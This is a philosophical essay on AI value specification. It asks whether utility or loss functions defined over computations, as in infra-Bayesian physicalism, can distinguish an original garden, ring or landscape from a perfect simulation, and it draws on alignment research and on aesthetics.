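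His account of meaning also suggests another interpretation of her wish, that she wants roses of the kind she has always lived among, whatever they turn out to be made of. She would still want them if she learned that we live in a simulation, because simulated roses would be the only ones she had ever known. If we don't live in one, the wish gives her a reason to prefer the flower bed to a perfect copy on a computer. A computationalist can accept that her wish would be unchanged in the first case, but not that she has a reason to prefer the flower bed in the second.

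## The case for stating values in physical or everyday terms

A gardener who wants the kind of roses she has always lived among needs a way to refer to them. A list of programs doesn't provide one, because a program is the same wherever it runs. She could describe the roses as arrangements of matter, treat them as things in her own model of the world, or attach value directly to the statement "my roses are alive". There are serious arguments for each option, but each has to handle changes of theory. That difficulty led Kosoy and Appel to give up on physical domains.

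### Preferences inside a physical world

Oesterheld (2015) argues in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* that because people consist of the same matter as everything else, a theory that starts from physics has to work out which objects have preferences and what they prefer. Economists usually take people and their utility functions as given, but Oesterheld tries to work them out for preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible.

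He models the physical world as a generalized cellular automaton, like the Game of Life except that the cells need not form a grid. An object is a finite group of cells in particular states. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

To find out what a strange organism wants, one might put it in different surroundings and see what it brings about. But some results are too common to reveal a preference. Entropy, for example, increases whether or not the organism is there. Oesterheld captures both points with Bayes' theorem:

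P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here u is a utility function and s is the fact that a certain object exists at a certain time. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put that object there. P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions.

Suppose there are only two candidates for u: one that values a living garden, with a prior probability of 0.1, and one that is indifferent to everything, with a prior of 0.9. A chooser who wanted a living garden might pick an automatic sprinkler with probability 0.09, and an indifferent chooser might pick it with probability 0.01. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.009 in both cases, so for the sprinkler, the garden candidate gets a weight of ½. If the corresponding probabilities for a pebble are 0.0001 and 0.01, the garden candidate's weight is only about 0.001.

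Oesterheld defines an object's welfare as the sum of all utility functions, each multiplied by its weight, and then adds up the welfare of every object at every time. He does not have to decide which objects are agents, because he expects nearly all of a pebble's weight to go to indifferent utility functions.

The construction relies on several things that Oesterheld does not supply. The two priors are subjective, and P(s | u) requires a theory of rational choice, which decision theorists disagree about. Doubling a utility function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged but makes them count twice as much in the total. Oesterheld also warns that trivial objects could dominate the sum. If each pebble's preference for lying still had a weight of 0.001, 500 pebbles would count as much as the sprinkler. No computer could carry out the full calculation.

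The domain of the utility function matters most for the gardener. Because the function here takes the whole physical history as input, it can rank a flower bed above a computer that simulates it. Oesterheld's method might not reveal this preference if she has never come across a simulated garden, since her past behaviour would then be the same whether or not she had the preference. Oesterheld suggests that one could also ask an organism what it would do, or examine its internals.

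### When the physics turns out to be wrong

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, shows that a fixed physical domain can fail badly. In its example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make diamonds. They define a diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and they let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms so that it can always count the diamonds.

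Suppose an agent wants to make diamonds but can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer and stops caring about the carbon around it. It behaves just like an agent that believes in quantum matter but assigns it no value.

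Oesterheld's approach should handle a change of physics better, because it infers preferences from objects. One can write down the new states and the new rule, find the gardener among them, and infer her preferences again. But the prior now gives more weight to utility functions that are short in the language of the new theory. A description of "a living garden" in terms of quantum fields would be enormously long, so most of the weight might go to a simpler function that happens to agree with it in ordinary cases.

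Kosoy and Appel could fairly call the link between fields and roses a bridge rule. The best reply is that Oesterheld, like de Blanc, applies one fixed method to every physical theory. If an agent judged the theories before applying the method, the method would not distort its beliefs about physics, but the agent could still be wrong about what the gardener wants.

### Values over the things in a person's model

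People valued roses long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes directly. For example, a person infers a tree from the light that reaches their eyes. A person's model doesn't have to specify everything in advance, so someone can value the happiness of a stranger they will never think about.

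Wentworth stresses that people care about the true values of these variables, not their estimates of them. He imagines an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person only wants genocides to stay out of the news.

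A latent variable is part of a person's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and isn't satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about this wish. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, corresponds to each latent variable, and what "corresponds" means. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the things the person values.

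Wentworth thinks at least some variables in people's models of the world correspond to something in the world itself. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree helps it predict others. The same should be true of roses. The alien could also recognize a rose's growth pattern in a simulation, but flower beds and computers differ in many other ways, so it wouldn't need to put them in the same category.

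The bridge-rule objection seems strong here, because absurd hypotheses like the one about red paperclips are short in everyday terms. A commenter on the Arbital article suggests a good reply. Whatever process taught an AI what the word "programmer" refers to can keep working under a new physical theory, and the AI will probably adjust its beliefs about the word's meaning along with its beliefs about physics. The agent then learns the link between physics and valued things from evidence. Kosoy says much the same about the link between physics and programs in her own theory, so she can't easily reject this reply in principle.

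Values stated in physical terms are still difficult to specify in detail. Arbital considers identifying diamonds as whatever causes a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, but warns that simulators like those in Kosoy and Appel's acausal attack could make themselves the most probable cause of the pictures. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on a model that the agent learns, and grants that any such definition has to assume something about the environment.

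Kosoy has sketched an answer to Wentworth that doesn't define values over computations. The agent keeps a fixed everyday model, with Knightian uncertainty about how the model's states change, and defines its rewards on those states. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its own states to the everyday ones, and the hypothesis and the everyday model must agree about how things change. These maps look like the bridge rules that she and Appel criticized, though the requirement to agree constrains them. She mentioned infra-Bayesian physicalism as another possible approach, but said it was unclear whether one could reasonably apply it to humans.

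### Translating a value automatically

De Blanc's method, which he tested on the four-cell and five-cell corridors, is an explicit attempt to find such a map. Each of his models has a table T for every action, which gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, and a table A, which gives the probability of each sensory signal in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that minimize

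Σ [D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum is over actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation to the first. The first term starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It then compares this with the new model's own prediction. The second term does the same in the opposite direction, and the last two compare the predicted signals.

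In the corridor test, translating an end cell of the old model into the new model and back gives the same cell. A middle cell returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85, so a value that depended on a particular middle cell would become slightly less precise.

De Blanc would answer the bridge-rule objection by saying that programmers could state the utility function in one ontology and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on, so the translations would not be part of the hypotheses. But each model still needs its table A, which connects states to sensory signals, so Kosoy and Appel's objection to bridge rules for observations still applies.

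The method also matches states only by their behaviour and signals, not by their labels. Suppose a new ontology contains physical gardens and simulated ones that no action could tell apart. The method would probably match both to the old "garden" and give them the same utility. A value stated in everyday terms would then treat the two gardens as computationalism does, although the gardener might want to distinguish them once she learned of the difference.

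### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the informal principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default one should feel about Y as one felt about X. Its example is an imaginary species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake. When scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, members of the species could conclude that there is no such thing as warmth and despair, or they could accept that this motion is what warmth has always been. The principle supports the second response.

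An agent can consistently value particle motion or consistently stop caring about warmth, so the argument can't rest on consistency alone. It appeals instead to people who haven't yet decided, on the grounds that it wouldn't be sensible to end up valuing nothing.

Some rescues require a further choice. If the species had valued the "heat" of both chili peppers and fires, it would have to decide whether both still mattered. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds but is heavier. The closest match in the new theory can also be the wrong one. Someone who believed heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to value caloric, could look for the most similar thing in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the original feeling about warmth and rescuing that instead.

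The principle explains why the gardener can keep loving roses after learning about quantum fields. It doesn't automatically give her a reason to value a simulated rose on her own computer, because her roses didn't turn out to consist of that program.

According to Arbital, the connection between two levels can feel like a mysterious bridging law when it is hard to picture, but a sock simply is a set of woven threads, and no extra law is needed to make it exist. This is convincing about what exists, but it doesn't resolve Kosoy and Appel's worry about the length of the description. Specifying which arrangements of fields are roses may still take a great deal of information.

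### Attaching value to propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the researcher Abram Demski questions the assumption that values need a complete description of the world. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, in which an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and its utility is a computable function of those configurations. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function must compute beauty from a description of quarks.

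Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey-Bolker approach, an agent assigns a probability P and a value V directly to propositions, with higher values being better. It can combine propositions using "and", "or" and "not", but no proposition has to describe the whole world. If A and B can't both be true, the values must satisfy

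V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, the gardener may assign a probability of 0.6 and a value of 10 to "my garden is alive and physical", and a probability of 0.2 and a value of 6 to "my garden is alive and simulated". The value of "my garden is alive" is then the probability-weighted average, (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) / 0.8 = 9. Unlike a loss function over computations, this approach lets her value the two gardens differently even if they run the same programs.

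When she learns quantum field theory, she adds new propositions and keeps the old ones. She can split "my garden is alive" into a case where quantum fields make up the garden and a case where they don't. If she doesn't care which is true, she gives both cases a value of 9, and the formula returns 9 for the original proposition. Someone who wants chairs in a classical universe and sofas in a quantum one can express that too. Even the ghosts are less of a problem, because a person can still value "the ghosts are happy" while thinking it almost certainly false.

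The bridge-rule objection now concerns probabilities. To use a theory of quantum fields, the gardener has to know how likely her garden is to be alive given a particular state of the fields. Demski's approach starts from the agent's point of view, where the agent infers both chairs and quarks from experience, so she can treat this as an ordinary question of evidence. But it doesn't provide a prior that would protect her from the strange hypotheses that worry Kosoy and Appel.

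Demski also wants to allow preferences that no program can evaluate. Suppose that pushing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that checks each day for a push will run forever if there isn't one. An agent can still estimate the value and update its estimate as days pass. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never push the button, and a 25% chance that it will do so on the first day, the expected value is 0. After a first day without a push, the chance that it ever will falls to one third, and the expected value to about −3.3. A wish that a forest never be cut down has the same structure.

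Kosoy doubts that we need such preferences, and she gave an example in which this method fails. Suppose someone picks a random program at the start, and the button gets pushed if and when the program halts. Each day is easy to simulate, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pushed.

Kosoy's main objection, in a review of Demski's essay, is that the Jeffrey-Bolker approach only hints at a solution to ontological crises. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how their values change with experience, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. This seems right, because the formula only checks whether a set of values is consistent, and the gardener had to choose the two new 9s herself. Kosoy adds that the approach is unnecessary because infra-Bayesian physicalism solves the problem while keeping a utility function, though its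 main drawback is the monotonicity principle. That reply is less persuasive for human values, because it depends on the gardener being able to state her wish for physical roses in terms of programs.

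## Whether values over computations can tell an original from a simulation

A gardener who wants physical roses may be able to express that wish as a preference over programs, depending on which substitutes she would accept. If she would reject even a simulation that runs every program her garden runs, a short proof shows that she can't. But most simulations leave out many of those programs, and a loss function over computations can rank many of these simulations below the real garden.

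### What the loss function leaves out

Kosoy and Appel's agent discards the physical state before it calculates its loss, L(y, α), which depends only on the true outputs of programs (y) and the assignments that the physical world leaves open (α). Two worlds with the same y and the same α therefore have the same loss, even if their physical states differ, so no loss function in the theory can rank either world above the other.

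For two finished worlds, only α has to match. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so y is the same in every physical world.

The result also holds for an agent that is unsure which world it lives in. A physical hypothesis affects a policy's expected loss only through the beliefs about y and α that the bridge transform returns. If two hypotheses lead to the same beliefs, every policy has the same expected loss under both, and the agent has no preference about which one is true.

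A small example shows how much has to match. Suppose the list contains three programs, which model the growth of some roses, the soil beneath them, and the circuits of a computer. Each program outputs 0 or 1, so Γ has eight members.

| World | Roses | Soil | Circuits | Members of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical garden | fixed | fixed | open | 2 |
| Computer that simulates the roses | fixed | open | fixed | 2 |
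| Computer that simulates the roses and the soil | fixed | fixed | fixed | 1 |
| Physical garden, plus a computer that simulates its roses and soil | fixed | fixed | fixed | 1 |

The last two worlds have the same α, so they get the same loss. If a computer is already simulating the roses and the soil, adding the physical garden doesn't change the loss. The first two worlds have different α, and a loss function that depends on the soil program can assign a loss of 0 to the physical garden and 1 to the computer that simulates only the roses. So a computationalist can accept the proof without accepting every simulation.

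The computer that simulates both the roses and the soil runs everything that the physical garden runs, as well as its own circuits, so the monotonicity principle prevents the 2021 theory from ranking it below the garden. The same holds for whole worlds. Suppose one could read the complete state of a small world off a computer in a larger one. Any program output that makes a difference to the small world also makes a difference to the computer, so the larger world fixes every output that the small one fixes. (This follows from Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.10 if we treat the small world as a coarse description of the larger one.) The 2021 theory therefore ranks a complete simulation at least as high as the original.

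The 2025 version drops the monotonicity principle, so a loss can rise when the computer's own programs run. But its loss function has the same domain, so the proof about matching worlds still applies.

### Two worlds that simulate each other

In the 2022 interview, Filan raised the problem by describing two worlds. One runs on quantum mechanics but simulates a classical universe, and the other runs on classical mechanics but contains a classical computer that simulates a quantum world. He might have thought he could tell them apart, but it seemed to him that the loss function of infra-Bayesian physicalism couldn't distinguish them. Kosoy replied, "That's about right."

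This pair helps explain why she had just ruled out wanting chairs in a classical universe and sofas in a quantum one. Each world runs both classical and quantum physics, so a wish that depends on which physics runs applies equally to both worlds.

The match is only "about right" because an exact one is hard to arrange. World A runs a program that models a quantum world with a large computer in it. To run the same program, world B has to simulate that computer and the classical universe inside it. If that classical universe also has to match B, the simulations nest endlessly, which is impossible in a finite world. A loss function could therefore distinguish A from B by assigning value to a program that models the whole of A. This still wouldn't express a preference about which physics is fundamental, because a third world that simulated all of A would run that program too.

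Kosoy told Filan that people may object to this indifference, or may find it "kind of liberating" because they no longer have to explain how a thing in a simulation differs from a thing outside one. She said we might all be simulations running inside quantum strings, and asked whether that would mean we aren't real.

This argument is persuasive when the question concerns the whole universe. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that the trees in a lifelong simulation are real trees. The argument is less persuasive when a gardener has to choose between a flower bed and a server simulating one, because she knows which is which and can check by digging. Someone who sees no point in asking whether we live inside quantum strings can still think that this difference is obvious.

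Kosoy called caring only about computations the "radical answer" of a purist, adopted because a loss over physical states would bring back bridge rules. Anyone who accepts that answer and still prefers the flower bed has to find a difference between the two gardens in the programs.

### Valuing the garden's surroundings

One possible way to tell a real garden from a simulation is by its surroundings. Whoever writes T, the transition program in Kosoy and Appel's recipe, can widen the garden's state to include the soil, the climate, the insects and the neighbours' gardens. A computer that simulates only the roses then gets a loss of 1.

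A programmer might try to save effort by simulating only the roses and feeding in live measurements of everything else. This could work for rain, which falls in much the same way whether or not the garden exists, but it fails for bees. In the widened program, bees visit the roses and carry pollen next door, while the bees outside the computer find no roses and go elsewhere. Measuring those outside bees doesn't determine the program's output, so the computer has to simulate the bees and the neighbours' gardens too. Widening the program therefore captures part of what many gardeners want, which is for the garden to affect the place around it.

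It also makes it harder for the physical garden to qualify. A single unpredicted frost could already give the physical garden a loss of 1, and a model of a valley will be wrong about more things than a model of a rose bed. A computer may be the only thing that runs the valley model unless the model is very accurate or its outputs are coarse.

At the extreme, the valued program computes the history of an entire physical world, and a garden counts only if its plants appear in that history as plants, not as data in a computer. But Kosoy and Appel's recipe for cellular automata accepts any starting conditions, so a computer could run a tiny world that obeys the same laws as ours and contains one garden, a lamp and some rain, and that garden would count. To exclude it, the loss function has to require a history that shares our world's past.

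With that requirement, a server in the gardener's town gets a loss of 1 unless it simulates the town and everything else, including itself. A larger universe could still simulate our whole world from outside. That universe would run the history that contains the flower bed, and its loss would be 0 even if it had no soil of its own.

This may be close enough for a gardener who wants roses of the kind she has always lived among. She has a reason to prefer roses in a flower bed to roses simulated on a server, and she would lose nothing if our world turned out to be a simulation. It isn't enough for someone who wants roses that exist at the base level of reality.

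### Tying the garden to the gardener's own program

The gardener's values could also specify that the garden has to be hers. Kosoy and Appel's first recipe for hidden states already does this by requiring the agent's own observations to match the garden's states. This excludes even a perfect simulated garden if it runs on a distant server and the gardener never sees it.

This does not rule out a good enough headset, which would give her program the same inputs as a physical garden. One can extend the program to cover her body as well as her mind, so that it includes eating the lettuce, sneezing from the pollen, and getting soil in a cut on her hand. That rules out the headset, which supplies no lettuce, but a simulation that includes her body still qualifies.

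The underlying difficulty is that a program has no location, so it can't pick out a flower bed by pointing at it, as a person can. Kosoy explained to Filan that her agent finds itself in a hypothesis by searching for where its source code runs and what inputs it receives there. For this agent, "here" can only mean wherever its code receives a certain input. If the code receives the same input in a town and in a simulation of the town, nothing in the theory distinguishes the original.

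A computer could even take over partway through the gardener's life. Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity that the theory requires of an agent's history. Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical, so a history is continuous if the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped. By this standard, a simulation could start tomorrow morning, because the gardener's physical life has already fixed her program's earlier outputs.

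Under the best-history rule, the result could be worse than indifference. If the simulated gardener's roses flourish and the physical gardener's die, the loss is 0, so an AI with this loss function has no further reason to help the physical gardener.

A loss that refers to the agent's own program could distinguish planting the flower bed from starting the simulation. While the agent is deciding what to do, it treats its own output as open, so y differs between the two outcomes. If the loss is 0 when its program outputs "plant" and 1 when it outputs "simulate", the agent will choose to plant. However, the loss now depends on the agent's choice and not on the garden. If someone swapped the wires behind two buttons, the agent would press the one marked "plant", start the simulation, and still get a loss of 0. The loss would also be 0 if the agent and both buttons were simulated.

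### Counting only the copies in baseline reality

Kosoy and Appel suggest a more direct fix in their list of future research. One could design a non-selfish loss function that counts only the "baseline reality" copies of an agent, so that a predictor's simulations of the agent don't affect the agent's loss. They don't say how to construct this function.

Whether anyone could construct it depends on what "baseline" means. If it means the world outside a particular predictor's computer, one can value a program that models the whole scene, including the predictor. A garden counts only if it appears in the scene as plants. If the predictor simulates the agent watering a garden, that garden appears only as data in the predictor's memory, so it doesn't count. This is the widened program again, and it would fail if a predictor simulated the entire scene, including itself.

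If "baseline" means the base level, the proof rules out any construction. In the earlier example, one world has a physical garden and a computer simulating it, and the other has the same computer but no garden. A loss function that counted only base-level gardens would have to give the first world 0 and the second 1, although α is the same in both.

The 2021 theory adds a further obstacle, because an agent can never be certain that a program isn't running. For example, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models a simple agent that acts in a quantum environment and records what it observes. Different copies of the agent have different records, and the highest probability the theory allows for the world running a copy with a given record is always 1. According to the article, this is because one can always extend the physical model to include another copy with that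 record. In the same way, one can always add a computer outside our universe that is simulating it. An agent that plans for the worst case can't rule out such a computer, so a wish to be at the base level wouldn't help it decide what to do.

The same article shows that an agent can have several copies even without a simulator. It gives a counterexample to the claim that a quantum world runs the agent on only one history, though it suggests that the claim might hold in the limit of many available actions. So there might be several gardeners with different gardens even at the base level, and the loss function would need a rule for combining them.

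Under the 2025 theory, one could also try raising the loss whenever a known kind of simulator is running. This could rank a complete simulation below a physical garden. But if a botanist simulates the physical garden in a laboratory, the loss rises too, because the manifest facts are the same as when only the simulation exists. An agent with this loss function would therefore have a reason to stop the botanist. The loss also would not rise for a simulator built on physics that nobody had thought to list.

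### What a complete simulation would cost

In practice, someone has to build the simulation, and each extra thing the valued program covers increases the resources required. A physical garden doesn't have this problem because its surroundings, including the rain, already exist.

The costs in the table below are invented and use the same units as the loss. Before costs, the loss is 0 for a world that runs the valued program and 1 for any other world.

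| | Physical garden | Simulation of the roses | Simulation of the roses and their surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Total loss if only the roses matter | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Total loss if the surroundings matter too | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.5 |

An agent that values only the growth of the roses will choose to simulate them. If it also values their surroundings, it will choose the physical garden for as long as computing takes a lot of resources. It then behaves like someone who wants the original, even though its loss function doesn't mention anything physical.

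If computing became twenty times cheaper, the full simulation would cost 0.025 and the agent would switch to it. Someone who valued the original for its own sake would keep the flower bed unless its being the original was worth less to her than the 0.005 she would save by switching. Until the price falls, both would choose the flower bed, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

When a value covers the entire world, a computer that occupies only part of that world can't faithfully simulate every state the value applies to, however cheap computers become. Suppose the world consists of N cells, each of which is on or off, so that it has 2ᴺ possible states. A computer that occupies only M of those cells has 2ᴹ states, which is too few to represent each state of the world separately. It could still simulate a smaller world, or one regular enough to describe briefly.

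This limit keeps a simulation from replacing the physical garden only if the valued program's output must be fully detailed. Less detailed outputs keep small errors in the theory from disqualifying real plants, but they also reduce the computation a simulation needs. Someone designing a loss function would have to choose a level of detail low enough that the physical garden reliably qualifies and high enough that a simulation still takes too much computation, and there may be no such level.

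### A value or a mistake

Preferences over computations cannot express a preference for an original over a complete copy of it and its surroundings, even if the program includes all of those surroundings, because no fact about programs distinguishes the two. This is a flaw in the theory only if preferring the original is a genuine value and not a mistake.

According to the stronger doctrine that Ogren attaches to infra-Bayesian physicalism, what exists depends only on which computations run. Two worlds with the same manifest facts would then be the same world described in two ways. Preferring one to the other would be a mistake, like preferring the morning star to the evening star when both are Venus.

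Computationalism about value doesn't include that doctrine. Kosoy and Appel's agent has beliefs about physical states, and its hypotheses can distinguish a world with a physical garden from one with only a simulation. If one of those hypotheses can be true and the other false, a preference between the two worlds concerns a real difference. The agent can't have that preference, but only because of the choice to define its values over computations.

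A computationalist can reply that an agent's values should make sense under every theory of physics it might adopt, and that a preference for physical soil may not. This is a good reason to keep the preference out of the loss function of an agent that has to compare many such theories, but a weaker reason to tell the gardener she is mistaken, since people often want things they couldn't define in the terms of an unfamiliar physics.

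Kosoy also can't dismiss the difference on the grounds that the gardener would never notice it. If the gardener's mind is a computation, it runs on the same inputs in both worlds, so she would think and say the same things. But Nozick's husband never noticed that he was being deceived either, and Kosoy rejects losses over observations because people care about things they don't observe.

The gardener has to say what the copy still lacks once it includes the soil, the bees, the neighbours and herself. Her only answer may be that it isn't the original. A computationalist will see her preference for the original as a habit she formed when every copy she met lacked something else as well. She can reply that she wants the original for its own sake, and that this needs no more explanation than the computationalist's own liking for trees and happy people.

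## Values that depend on where a thing came from

Philosophers who write about art, nature and love have tried to explain why someone might want an original for its own sake. Their arguments support three preferences that are easy to confuse: for a kind of history, such as being made by hand; for one particular object, such as this ring and no other; and for a continuing relation, such as a friendship of twenty years. A loss function over computations can express part of each preference, but much less of the preference for a particular object than of the preference for a continuing relation.

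### Arts in which a perfect copy is not the work

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an art "autographic" if even an exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. Painting is the standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that only the canvas Raphael painted in 1505 is the Madonna del Granduca. One etching can have many genuine prints, but etching is still autographic because each print has to come from the artist's own plate. Music and literature are "allographic". An orchestra that plays the right notes has performed Beethoven's Fifth, whichever copy of the score it reads from.

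A program is allographic in this sense, since it remains the same program on any machine. A loss function over computations therefore treats every valued thing as allographic, like a symphony. This conflicts with how people now classify paintings, but Goodman thought the classification depended on the history of each art. Music was autographic before it acquired a notation, and he regarded architecture as a mixed and transitional case. A computationalist could suggest that painting should become allographic too, but that would be a proposal to change what people value rather than an account of what they value now.

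Goodman also argued that it matters which of two paintings is the original even if a viewer can't yet see any difference between them. Knowing that one is a copy gives the viewer a reason to look for differences, and looking trains the eye to find them. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, stresses that Goodman claimed only that knowing about forgeries changes how one should look, not that forgeries are worse than originals.

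This argument seems to work only if someone might eventually see a difference. The philosopher Gregory Currie imagined machines that copy paintings molecule by molecule, so that no amount of training would help a viewer tell a copy from its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Goodman could say these machines turn painting into something like etching, where a work has many genuine instances that all derive from one source. Each copy would still need the right kind of history to be genuine, but nobody would have a reason to insist on one particular canvas.

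### A coast that a mining company promises to restore

In *Faking Nature* (1982), Elliot applies a similar idea to landscapes. A company wants to strip sand dunes to extract rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them afterwards. Elliot uses the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that re-creating the dunes would make up for destroying them. He rejects it even on the assumption that nobody could tell the restored dunes from the old ones. He argues that people value wild places partly for their unbroken connection with a past that humans did not shape, and that restoration cannot re-create this connection.

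Elliot argues mostly from cases. In one, a council engineer who needs to lay sewage pipes offers to replace a fragile garden sculpture with an indistinguishable replica, which the owner would hardly accept as full compensation. In another, someone treasures a delicate carving until they learn that the carver used the bone of a person killed for the purpose, and they can no longer value it in the same way even though the carving hasn't changed.

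Elliot also ranks three substitutes for wilderness. In his example, John loves wild forests, and someone deceives him first with an experience machine, then with a plastic forest, and then with a real forest replanted after strip-mining. Each substitute is better than the one before, and the replanted forest is far better than the plastic one. But even the replanted forest gives John less than he wanted, because he wanted a forest that nobody had contrived. Elliot grants that some natural things, such as disease, are bad, that improving a barren landscape can be good, and that other values may sometimes justify the mine.

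An engineer might object that two landscapes alike in every detail must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that this assumes nothing outside a landscape's present state can affect its value. The comparison with forgery is easier to attack. Light (1998) rejects it in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, arguing that malicious restorations need to be considered morally separately from other kinds. This seems right, since volunteers who replant a hillside that somebody else stripped long ago aren't faking anything. But Light's argument is compatible with Elliot's main point, because the volunteers may well agree that the old forest was worth more.

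### Keeping the valuable things that exist

Elliot would presumably be satisfied with any forest that had the right sort of past. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended an attachment to particular things in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Someone who cares only about the total amount of value should destroy a good thing whenever something slightly better would replace it. Cohen thought that this treats valuable things as mere containers for value. He argued that we should have some bias towards keeping the valuable things that already exist, though a large enough gain can outweigh it.

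Cohen distinguished valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its connection with oneself. His example of a personal connection was an eraser he had used since he became a lecturer. He did not want a better eraser, or another just as worn.

One objection is that this is only a prejudice in favour of the status quo. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for such prejudice in 2006. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity should explain why its present level is the best. Cohen can answer this, because he claims only that replacing a valuable thing destroys it, not that the present is best. He has more difficulty saying how much change a thing can survive. A college replaces its members, its rules and eventually its stones, and at some point a conservative has to decide whether the college still exists.

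### Love and a shared past

In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that the relationship itself, including the history two people share, justifies love. If a friend's wit and kindness justified it instead, we should be willing to exchange the friend for someone wittier and kinder, or for an exact double who has not shared that history.

Kolodny holds that love is directed at the person, while the relationship makes that love appropriate. This is his reply to the objection that people love their friends, not their friendships. His account is much more persuasive about a friend of twenty years than about love at first sight, where there is no relationship yet to justify the love.

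### Putting a history into the valued program

A preference for a kind of history is the easiest to translate into a preference over computations, because a program can include how a thing came about. For handmade rings, the program can take the shape of the gold and the movements of a jeweller's hands, and return the gold's next shape. A factory that stamps out its own design does not run this program, so its rings get a loss of 1.

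The same method applies to a case from Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*. A listener, Smith, admires a dazzling piano recording, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses enthusiasm for it, and Dutton finds something legitimate in this reaction. A computationalist can agree, because the program of a pianist playing at that speed never ran.

The designer of the program still has to decide which parts of a history count. Dutton ties the value of art to what the artist achieved. In objection, Irvin describes a painter who is losing her sight and has to work through a small magnifying glass. She overcomes more than other painters do, but a clash of style between two parts of her picture is still a flaw. A program that gave extra credit for every obstacle would rate the picture too highly.

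Elliot wants humans not to interfere with the dunes. This looks harder to express, because the monotonicity principle doesn't allow an agent to want a program not to run, but an agent can instead value a history in which nobody interferes. Let T model the wind, sand and plants, with human actions as part of its input. The ordinary loss could be 0 for dunes that nobody ever mined, 0.3 for dunes that a company mined and restored, and 1 for dunes that it permanently destroyed. If the company keeps its promise to restore the dunes, the loss is still 0.3, much as Elliot would want.

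The company could instead mine the dunes, restore nothing, and run a computer simulation of how they would have developed if left alone. The coast has already fixed the outputs of T for the centuries before mining, so the computer only has to simulate what comes after. The history without mining is then real by Kosoy and Appel's definition, and the loss under the best-history rule is 0. An agent with this loss function would prefer the simulation to a restored coast. Elliot, however, ranked the plastic forest far below the replanted one, and the simulation would not provide even a physical imitation of the dunes.

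### The ring and its duplicate

A jeweller makes a wedding ring by hand, and a woman wears it for thirty years before losing it in the sea. A company offers to simulate the ring's whole history, including its making, the wedding and every scratch since, and then to build an atom-for-atom duplicate from the simulation's final state.

Suppose her loss function depends on a program that takes the ring's shape and a year's wear and returns the ring's shape a year later. The program starts from the shape the jeweller made, and she wants the history to continue for another ten years. The loss is 0 if the world determines the outputs for all forty years and 1 if it doesn't. The two duplicates in the table replace the ring before the next year's wear begins.

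| World | Years of the ring's history that the world fixes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| She never loses the ring and wears it for ten more years | 1–40 | 0 |
| She wears a new ring by the same jeweller | 1–30 | 1 |
| She wears the duplicate, after the company replays the history | 1–40 | 0 |
| She wears an exact duplicate without any replay | 1–40 | 0 |

The new ring fails because it has no scratches and so can't determine how the scratched ring would wear over another year, whereas the duplicate wears exactly as the original would have and therefore succeeds. If she wants the very ring that was on her finger at her wedding, the duplicate does not satisfy her, but her loss function cannot represent the difference between the duplicate and the original.

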